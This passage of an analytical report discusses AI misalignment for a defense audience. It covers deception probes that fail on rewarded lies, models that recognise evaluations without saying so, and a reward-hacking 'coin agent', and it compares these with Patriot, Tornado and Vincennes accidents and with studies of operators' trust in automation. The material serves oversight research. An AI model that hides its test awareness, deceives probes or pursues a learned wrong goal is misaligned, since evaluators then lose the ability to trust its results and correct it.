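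An open-ended search is harder to judge. *Conditional misalignment* warns that common fixes for emergent misalignment can leave it hidden except in certain contexts, like a backdoor that formed by accident. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), researchers used Petri to look for such accidental backdoors in models trained with a new method meant to limit them. Petri held 20 conversations with each model, and the researchers then tested every model on the prompts that had provoked the most harm. In the models trained with the new method, they found no backdoors that the original model did not already have. They call this weak evidence because Petri could have missed one.

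Probes can fail badly on deception that a model learned through rewards. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained models to play a game in which the instructions give a secret number, 0 or 1. A model earned points for telling an ally the truth and for lying to a rival. Jayabahu used only conversations with allies to build a probe that reads the secret number from the activations. On conversations with rivals, the probe's average AUC was 0.006, meaning it ranked almost every pair of a 0 and a 1 the wrong way around.

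With an ally, the true number is always the one the model should report, so the probe could have learned to read either. With a rival, the two are always opposites. A probe that reads the number to report will therefore look like a perfect lie when someone scores it against the truth:

AUC for the truth = 1 − AUC for the number to report

Jayabahu's probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000, although it also had about twice as many training examples. The model's activations still contained the truth, and the first probe had been detecting something else.

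This repair requires examples of the model lying, labeled with the right answers. A team worried about an unknown fault may not have such examples, as a team that planted the deception would. The game is also much simpler than real use, and when models had to work out the secret number for themselves, none learned to deceive reliably. Jayabahu rewarded the lies, so the models were doing what their trainer wanted, and the experiment is about learned deception rather than misalignment.

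Jayabahu also cites a study in which nobody had trained the models to defeat the probes. After further reinforcement learning, the probes' average AUC on unfamiliar topics across four models fell to 0.376, worse than guessing. Ordinary updates can therefore stop a detector from working. Under Hegseth's order to field new commercial models within 30 days of release, testers would have to revalidate their probes for each one.

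*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) uses deception that researchers had instructed, so it leaves open whether probes would also detect lies that nobody requested. A single probe may not be enough to detect different kinds of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes designed for a particular kind ranked among the top three detectors of that kind in only 8 of 16 cases, and it remains unclear how well they would work on AI agents that plan and use tools. An agency could use a probe as one alarm among several, but it should not accept a high score on instructed lies as evidence that a model has no unintended goal.

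### How often models notice a test

Evaluation awareness also arises without an attacker, and researchers have measured it in many models. The simplest measure is how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that this rate stayed below 5 percent in every condition for 11 of 15 models, while CNAS cited a rate of 80 percent for one model. A test manager can't take either figure as typical, because the rate depends on the test as well as the model.

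Models may also recognize a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the activations and written output of six open models. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was supposedly talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. For every model, the probe could distinguish real conversations from test questions with an AUC above 0.7 at its best layer. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses to test questions contained no sign of awareness. The probe's score for a prompt was also only weakly correlated (below 0.19) with whether the model would mention a test.

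An AUC of 0.7 is too low for a dependable detector, and the probe may be partly picking up differences in style between test questions and real conversations. The finding is still useful to defense testers because nobody had to plant the models' internal distinction between the two. It was already present in models trained only to predict text, and it became clearer after they were trained to follow instructions.

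The effect of test awareness on behavior varies. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that suppressing signs of test awareness made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to misbehave in some staged scenarios. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that associate stated awareness with more refusals and inflated safety scores. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which adding or removing statements of awareness had at most a small effect on open models' answers. The paper also warns that the rates of stated awareness developers typically publish may be unreliable.

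According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model had mentioned being in a test so often that the results could not be trusted. A Pentagon test plan could include a similar rule that a clean result does not count if the model mentions being tested more often than a set limit. A clean result below that limit could still be unreliable, because the model might have recognized the test without writing anything about it.

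## Fratricide and automation accidents as precedents

Few officers have seen a language model learn to cheat, but many know of accidents in which military equipment failed or killed allies without enemy tampering. Advocates can use these accidents to discuss misalignment in terms that soldiers already accept. CNAS, for example, introduces misalignment by first describing a Patriot air defense battery that missed an incoming missile in 1991 and Patriots that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. An enemy was nearby each time, but investigators attributed the failures to software, procedures and training.

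### A rounding error at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile struck an Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that the attack also wounded 97 people and that no Patriot missiles were fired at the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains that a timing error had built up in the computer of Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit that protected Dhahran Air Base.

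A Patriot radar begins by searching widely. When it detects something like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate where the object should appear next. It then ignores everything outside that area, called the range gate. An error in the time puts the gate in the wrong place.

The error arose in four steps:

1. The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so after 100 hours it had reached 3,600,000.
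2. To convert the count to seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1. Computers work in binary, where 0.1 never ends (0.000110011001100...), just as 1/3 never ends in decimals.
3. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut the number short. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, gives the stored value as 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about 0.000000095.
4. Over 3,600,000 counts, this shortfall added up to about 0.34 seconds.

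GAO calculated that, at a Scud's speed, the timing error would put the gate off by 55 meters after 8 hours of continuous running, 137 meters after 20 hours and 687 meters after 100 hours. The system loses its target at about 137 meters, and Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

Skeel, a computer scientist, noticed that this did not fully explain the miss. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times have almost the same error, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of it. Suppose two pulses come one second apart after 100 hours. If the computer converts both times the old way, it gets 0.999999 seconds, which is close enough. But programmers had added a more accurate conversion during the Gulf conflict without inserting it everywhere the program needed it. If the computer converts the earlier time the old way and the later time the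 new way, it gets 1.3433 seconds.

An improvement to part of the program had therefore made the whole less accurate. This bears only a superficial resemblance to the third feature of misalignment, that it can do more harm as a system becomes more capable. Here, finishing the improvement would have removed the fault.

The Patriot's designers expected it to face Soviet aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In a test that lasted only those few hours, the gate would have shifted by a few dozen meters at most.

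The Army had a warning on February 11, when it received Israeli data that showed a 20 percent shift in the gate after 8 hours. Officials assumed that other users did not run their systems for that long, but they corrected the software and released a new version on February 16. They did not calculate when a Patriot would stop working. On February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

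In the meantime, crews could have reset the clock by turning the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds. Doing so every eight hours would have taken up about 0.3 percent of their operating time. The Israelis had found the problem because they attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had the same recorders but chose not to use them, fearing that they might shut the system down. That decision supports the Pentagon's later advice to leave diagnostic instruments in fielded systems.

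A working clock might not have saved the soldiers, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### Two allied aircraft in 2003

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The battery sent an automatic identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed both men in the Tornado.

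The Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), says that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement and that the Tornado had met the computer's criteria for a hostile missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

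The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF, which made the accident more likely. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through another battery's radio and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry listed eight contributory factors. A junior defense minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

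Of these accidents, the Patriot's comes closest to a badly specified objective. The system's programmers wanted it to recognize hostile missiles, but it could check only for signs of them, such as a certain flight path and no IFF reply. That night, a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF showed the same signs. The coin agent relied on a proxy in much the same way. But people wrote the Patriot's criteria, so investigators could read them and see that they were too broad, whereas the coin agent learned to "go right" without anyone writing that rule.

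On April 2, a Patriot shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 that it had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The defense analyst Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that interference between several Patriot radars operating close together may have produced a false track. In his account, an officer who believed an attack was coming ordered a battery to make its launchers ready. The battery was set to fire automatically, so it fired once the launchers were ready, without anyone making a separate decision to shoot.

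The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a classified report and published a summary. According to SpaceNews, the Board concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and their operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. The Board also found that combat identification systems performed poorly and the military could not combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

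Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the Board still considered the Patriot a "substantial success" because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. On those figures, two of the eleven targets that Patriots shot down, or 18 percent, were allied aircraft. In another incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

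### Why the crews trusted the system

The British inquiry found that Patriot crews learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training did not focus on identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the problem after the 2003 shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls a general's complaint about operators' "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation." Hawley blamed the way the Army had organized the work more than the individual crews. Automation had turned operators from controllers into supervisors, who sat through long uneventful periods and then had moments to catch a mistake by a machine that was usually right. The Army treated this as an easier job, gave it to less experienced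 soldiers, and trained them mostly in routine drills. Hawley argued that the job requires more expertise than the Army had assumed.

A crew's trust can be a reasonable response to what it has seen in training. If the simulator never includes a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF, operators will learn to trust the machine and get no practice in overruling it. (Psychologists call excessive deference to a machine automation bias.)

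This applies to misalignment because an operator who has seen a model do well whenever its learned goal matches the intended one has no reason to expect trouble when the two diverge. Hawley's remedy, operators with more expertise, would help with some misaligned systems. An expert on the coin agent's game would soon notice the agent running past coins. Expertise would help less with a model that produced plausible false reports about work the operator could not see.

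### A correct display misread on the *Vincennes*

Crews can also make mistakes when their equipment works correctly. On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used, and the captain fired about seven minutes later.

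Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the American military's inquiry, compared the crew's statements with data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending toward the ship and sending a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The recordings showed that it had climbed steadily and sent a civilian code. One operator may have picked up the military code from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because he had left his equipment set to that location.

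Fogarty concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit that expectation, which he called "scenario fulfillment." He found that Aegis had worked as designed, although the design did not make it easy to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. An operator had to call up the aircraft's altitude on a small display and compare successive numbers.

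Aegis would have done well that day on a narrow measure of reliability, but worse by Tate's definition of trustworthiness, which also requires that people dependably use the system correctly. The *Vincennes* case therefore supports testing crews and machines together. It is a weak precedent for misalignment because the machine worked correctly, and advocates who cite it may leave officers thinking that human error is the main danger.

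The *Vincennes* case complicates the Defense Science Board's recommendation for the Patriot. The Board wanted operators to play a greater role in choosing targets, but people on the *Vincennes* chose wrongly despite having good data. Human approval protects against a machine's errors only if the person can understand what the machine displays and has enough time to check it.

### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

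None of those systems learned its behavior from data the way a language model does. A more recent case did involve a language model, though the evidence for it is much weaker. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the American military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. The report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

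The Indian Express's *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* summarizes CNN's findings in detail. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and open-source information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the results as an intelligence report and sent it out.

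The military prepared to intercept the ship, and aircraft were already in the air. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, according to the Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Officials then examined the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it. They stopped the operation before anyone boarded the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

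The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first, because it put a false conclusion into the standard format. Commanders received a document that looked like any other and treated it as ordinary intelligence. They apparently did not know they were relying on a chatbot, whereas the Patriot crew knew that a machine had classified the Tornado.

CNN's sources described over-trust much as Hawley had. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, several said younger analysts were more likely to accept an AI tool's answers without enough scrutiny. Others said the technology put analysts under pressure to work faster. American agencies also had no single standard for checking what these tools produced.

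CNN relied on anonymous sources and could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. In The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, a Pentagon official says the military does not comment on specific intelligence reports and remains committed to "rigorous verification." The three senators who criticized the pace of adoption in September also asked for inspectors general to investigate the episode and reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated map data in a strike on Minab, Iran. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure. Advocates should therefore present the ship as a press report and rely more on Dhahran and the Tornado, which official investigators have explained.

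The public account also does not show whether the chatbot was misaligned, since it may only have misread the manifest. But CNAS warns that models trained to produce analysis may learn to aim for the appearance of rigor rather than actual rigor, and a model that had learned this could have written the same false answer.

An investigator with access to the model could try to tell these possibilities apart by giving it the same material many times and varying only the question. If the model had trouble reading manifests, it would probably make similar mistakes whether the analyst asked what the ship was carrying or if the cargo might be nuclear. If training had taught it to give users what they seemed to want, it would report nuclear components much more often when the question suggested them. The investigator would need the exact version of the model and a record of what the analyst typed,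 so agencies would have to keep both.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Researchers disagree about whether organizations can prevent accidents like these. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These technologies are complex, meaning their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in.

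Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but operators believed it had closed because of an indicator light, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The Tornado's crew had a similar problem. They had checked their IFF switches, but nothing in the cockpit showed that the equipment was not working.

The Ministry of Defence called the circumstances of the Tornado's loss "unique," according to FlightGlobal (2004). Perrow's theory suggests that their uniqueness should not reassure anyone. Suppose the IFF fails on one flight in 50, one battery in 10 lacks its communications equipment, and one returning flight in 20 follows a path like a missile's. If these conditions are independent, all three will coincide on one flight in 10,000, and a force that makes 20,000 flights should expect two such coincidences.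 Real conditions may not be independent. For example, the British inquiry thought the missing communications equipment might also have made it harder for the battery to obtain the unencrypted IFF codes.

The rival view, high reliability theory, came largely from Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley. They studied organizations that did dangerous work with surprisingly few serious accidents, including aircraft carriers, where crews land jets on a small moving deck. The researchers found that carrier crews trained constantly and watched one another's work, and that even a junior sailor who saw a hazard could stop a landing. If the theory is right, commanders can greatly reduce accident rates through training and organization.

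In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of accidents and close calls with American nuclear weapons. He had expected the history to favor high reliability theory but found more support for Perrow's.

Scharre used both theories in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He accepted Perrow's point that testing cannot eliminate accidents in complex, fast-moving systems. He also accepted that good organizations can make accidents rarer, as the Navy did with its submarine safety program after losing the USS *Thresher* in 1963. But he argued that such organizations depend on people who notice when something is wrong and adapt, and a fully autonomous weapon has no such person at the moment of firing.

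Scharre therefore proposed judging a weapon partly by how much damage it could do before someone regained control. A faulty weapon that fires every 10 seconds will fire about six times if its operator needs a minute to notice and stop it. If the operator has to approve every shot, the weapon might fire once before the operator notices the mistake. If the weapon is out of contact, it could keep firing until it runs out of ammunition.

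This measure applies equally well to a misaligned system, because the calculation doesn't depend on why the system failed. Perrow's theory is harder to apply because it attributes accidents to unexpected interactions among many parts, while a single model can learn a wrong goal and pursue it consistently. High reliability practices depend on people noticing trouble as it develops, so they would work better against a model like the coin agent than against one that hides its failures.

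### The precedents and the three features

The table compares the accidents with the coin agent.

| Case | Failure without enemy tampering? | Could it escape testing? | Worse as the system becomes more capable? | Did the system learn an unintended goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran, 1991 | Yes | Yes, in short tests | No, but worse with longer running | No |
| Tornado, 2003 | Yes | Yes, if tests left out friendly aircraft with a broken IFF | Partly | No, people wrote the criteria |
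| F/A-18, 2003 | Yes | The Board said the problem was no surprise | Partly | No |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Yes | Yes, since stress is hard to reproduce | No | No |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Apparently | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Coin agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The accidents best support the point that a system can fail without an enemy causing it. Alpha Battery's failure is a counterexample for any officer who believes that a system is sound if nobody has tampered with it. The Dhahran and Tornado accidents are also good evidence that a dangerous fault can go unnoticed until conditions change.

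The two shootdowns are only a partial precedent for how greater capability can make misalignment more dangerous. A missile that hits its targets more often makes a Patriot's classification errors deadlier. A better classifier makes those errors less likely, but it would only help CNAS's misaligned targeting system find more of the wrong targets.

The cases show excessive trust in machines and harm without hostile intent. No system in the four older cases pursued a goal of its own or resisted correction. A Patriot's crew could have corrected its clock by restarting it. The coin agent didn't resist correction either. The lack of a precedent for resistance is therefore a bigger problem for advocates who warn about scheming than for those who warn only about wrongly learned goals.

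### What a precedent has to do

Advocates can reply that a precedent only needs to make the audience willing to listen. An officer who remembers Dhahran will consider an argument about failure without sabotage, and the advocate can then explain how systems that learn are different. CNAS, for example, mentions the Patriot cases in a few sentences, then explains why it treats misalignment as a separate problem.

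This seems right to me, as long as the audience also hears the second half of the explanation. Officers know how their institutions responded to these accidents, and they may assume the same responses will work again. The Army corrected the Patriot's clock in new software, and the British inquiry asked for better IFF warnings and closer planning of airspace. CNAS says such incidents led to decades of investment in testing and verification, which worked reasonably well for conventional software because engineers could trace its rules. A busy official who hears only about the accidents would naturally conclude that the department already knows how to deal with this kind of problem.

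An accident may also lead to no remedy even when everyone accepts its cause. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Defense Science Board as "puzzled" that the deficiency behind the friendly fire had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

Advocates could make the Tornado case a closer analogy to misalignment by changing one fact. Suppose nobody had written the Patriot's criteria, and the system had instead learned them from thousands of recorded flights in which every fast, descending object without an IFF reply was a hostile missile. No one would have tampered with it, and it would have passed any test drawn from the same recordings. The inquiry would have found no line of code to tighten. It would have had to work out what the system had learned, and the Army would have had to retrain it with examples nobody had thought to include.

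## Surveys and experiments on trust and framing

Advocates who cite these accidents, or use defense vocabulary in general, are guessing how officers and officials will react. Researchers have measured how much military personnel trust AI and when they follow its advice. An experiment on climate change offers a comparison for the effect of describing a danger in different ways.

### Trust as a fact about the user

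*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely used account of trust in machines, defines trust as a person's belief that a machine will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose, and calibrated trust as trust that matches what the machine can do. A commander's example or a good demonstration can raise trust without changing the machine, so a program to increase trust may succeed while the model stays just as misaligned.

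Trust can be calibrated on average and still be wrong in particular conditions. Suppose a targeting aid is right 99 percent of the time in familiar conditions, but only 40 percent of the time in an unfamiliar condition that makes up 2 percent of its work. Overall it is right about 98 percent of the time (0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.978). An operator who always expects 98 percent accuracy will trust it far too much in the unfamiliar condition. Lee and See therefore also ask how *specific* trust is, meaning whether it varies with the system's functions and over time or attaches to the system as a whole.

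They also separate three grounds for trusting a machine: its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers intended. A clean record supports only trust based on performance. The coin agent, for example, performed well in training, but the way it earned the reward was faulty.

Defense writers often treat trust as something to increase. *Trust in AI*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, builds on a report by the contractor QinetiQ that treated trust as a fundamental component of military capability. Stassis (2026), in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, reports that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, thinks simulations and exercises will be key to boosting operators' trust in collaborative combat aircraft, the semiautonomous jets meant to fly alongside piloted ones. Simulations can calibrate trust as well as raise it, but only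 if they include situations in which the aircraft fails. The Patriot crews' training largely left out failures of their own system.

In *Will airmen trust AI?*, a September article for Defense One, Tucker (2026) presents the Air Force's plans as dependent on that trust. Tucker writes that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents. These can make people more willing to use an agent, but they are not evidence of what the agent has learned.

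The same month, *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) presented two views of AI. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Michael Hiatt of Epirus, speaking on a panel about drone defense at an Air Force conference, wanted airmen to trust their systems enough to "push that button" when they have only seconds, and he expected people to move gradually outside the decision loop. The panel worried that the enemy's AI might be fast and reckless and operate with less oversight, and its remedy does not address Coxon's concern about the builders' own systems.

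Too little trust can also do harm. EIN Presswire's *Luke Air Force Base shaping how the Air Force integrates artificial intelligence* describes a base survey with more than 170 responses. Many airmen were unsure how to use AI effectively and within the rules, and the survey team thought they might avoid it or use unapproved tools.

A test pilot's proposal shows how hard it can be to tell warranted trust from misplaced trust. *A Rulebook for Surprises*, published in War on the Rocks, argues that autonomous aircraft will sometimes act in ways that are unexpected but correct, so operators should expect surprises and judge them on their merits. Operators who stopped the aircraft at every surprise would lose much of its usefulness. But unexpected behavior may also be the first visible sign of a wrong goal, and an operator with seconds to decide can judge only whether the maneuver looks competent.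 The pilot's manual would rate risk by how hard a task is for the agent, which would help if it also flagged tasks unlike those in training.

### Whether people follow wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

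People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could make an officer rely on it more than no introduction would.

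The pattern is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because these figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would get 2.5, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so there were few people at the expert end of the curve.

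In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 U.S. Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Stated trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
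| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer when told the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when told the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, although both groups said they trusted AI about equally. Measuring only stated trust would have missed this difference. The adjusted figures control for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI, so the cadets' greater skill at the task probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain it, but they didn't test that, and the civilians had done the task three years before the cadets.

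The figures for rejecting correct advice, which the researchers call algorithm aversion, are harder to interpret. They cover 516 cadet rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524), so they appear to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. If so, a cadet who started with the right answer and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice.

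Both experiments differ from real use in a way that matters for misalignment. Each cadet saw only about two easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was wrong half the time, so nobody could become complacent. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more errors of automation bias when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A misaligned model with a long record of success would belong with the consistently accurate machines. The experiment also could not measure *omission* errors, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, and which a model that hides its faults would produce.

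Researchers have also found distrust among experienced personnel. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI system for choosing targets. They tended to resist its recommendations, especially when many bystanders might be harmed. Explanations of the recommendations reduced this resistance and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation. This is an improvement if the explanations are true, but false ones could reduce resistance that was justified. DARPA lists fluent explanations that misstate what a model did as an unsolved problem.

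### What senior officers look for

In October 2023, Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the services draw many of their generals and admirals. He used a *conjoint* experiment, which varies several features of a scenario at random so that the researcher can estimate the effect of each. The officers read about a large war in which the Army used a new AI technology, and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. Nine features varied:

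- the platform, the mission, the precision and the degree of human control
- civilian casualties, friendly casualties avoided and the contribution to success
- who regulated the technology and which other countries used it

Officers' trust in AI averaged 0.59 with moderate precision and 0.70 with maximum precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other features varied freely. The effect of precision, meaning the difference between these averages, was 0.11, or less than half a point on the original scale. Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when people kept some control and international rules applied. When Lushenko showed them the same scenario twice, 87 percent of their answers matched.

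He had expected use by China or Russia to raise trust, but he does not list it among the main influences. This is slight evidence against the idea that officers judge AI mainly by reference to an enemy. However, the finding is about rivals adopting a technology and does not cover sabotage.

None of the nine features describes how the system learned its behavior or whether its record would hold in new conditions, so an officer could give the highest rating to a precise, well-regulated system that had learned the wrong goal. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one perceives that it will perform as expected, and notes that some scholars call this "calibrated trust." Under Lee and See's definition, trust is calibrated only if that perception is correct. Lushenko himself warns that trust in AI may amount to over-reliance. He also says that people sometimes trust a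 machine because they have watched others use it, and he expects this effect to be strong in the military, where leaders set the culture.

Officers may also use AI that they do not trust. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) called the gap between approval and trust a serious problem. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reported that service members questioned the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a near-equal rival. High usage, which the Department of War plans to reward, would therefore not show that users trusted a model, let alone that their trust was justified.

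Perry's *Trust but Verify*, a paper from the Air Force's fellowship program, proposes a weighted assessment of language models' character, competence and control. Separating character from competence allows for the possibility that a capable model has the wrong goal. High competence could still offset poor character in a weighted total, so a buyer would need a minimum score for each.

### Assurance as a frame

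The aircraft experiments also tested a small part of the reliability framing. Experimenters told some participants that their adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" and told others that it was still in testing. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often after the first description. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference to them.

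Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of justified confidence, since a well-tested adviser deserves more weight. That is usually true, but the experimenters set accuracy independently of the description. The adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other, so the cadets were responding to the description. A developer could honestly have described the coin agent as extensively tested under its training conditions, and the cadets' response suggests that this description would have led future officers to rely on it more.

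In the larger study, the description mattered mainly to people who already trusted AI and made little difference to those with below-average trust. An advocate who offers better test evidence as the answer to misalignment may therefore reassure mainly the officers who already trust AI.

The cadets' opinions are more encouraging for advocates. Cadets were more likely than civilians to consider AI dangerous, with agreement exceeding disagreement by 36.2 percentage points among cadets and 16.2 among civilians. But the cadets mostly rejected calling AI "sinister," while the civilians slightly favored it. To understand misalignment, an audience has to start from a similar view, that a machine can be dangerous without being malicious. The survey had no question about what made AI dangerous, so some cadets may have been thinking of enemy AI.

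### The climate comparison

Climate advocates have also tried to give their case more authority by invoking national security. *A public health frame arouses hopeful emotions about climate change* (Myers, Nisbet and colleagues, 2012) tested this approach on 1,127 Americans, whom the researchers had already sorted into six groups, from alarmed about climate change to dismissive of it. Each person read a news article that presented climate change as a risk to the environment, public health or national security, and described the benefits of acting.

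The public health article was the most likely to produce emotions consistent with support for action. The national security article may have backfired by angering people who were doubtful or dismissive, the group that security language was supposed to persuade.

Perhaps doubters felt that someone was using a cause they valued to sell them one they rejected. If so, an officer who regards AI risk as science fiction could react the same way to a researcher who talks about warfighters. But because security is their job, defense readers may find the message more relevant than the general public does, or they may notice sooner when it is overstated. The study measured emotional reactions, so it does not show whether readers of the security article misunderstood the cause of climate change, which is the equivalent of the question about misalignment.

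### Alignment under the name "reliability and security"

Researchers have adopted the defense-friendly vocabulary to describe their own priorities. In *Expert Survey*, published by IAPS, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of "AI reliability and security" research. They invited 515 people, mostly researchers who had written papers in those areas, and 53 responded. Respondents rated an area's importance by whether solving its problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). They rated its tractability by whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The researchers then multiplied the two average ratings, each out of 5, to score the area's "promise."

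| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
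| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |

The ranking is fragile because most of these areas had only three or four raters. Four people rated the importance of scheming tests, and if one of them had given a score one point lower, the area would have fallen from third to a tie for fourth. Respondents also chose which fields to rate and were encouraged to stay within their expertise, so many were judging the value of their own work. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as directional.

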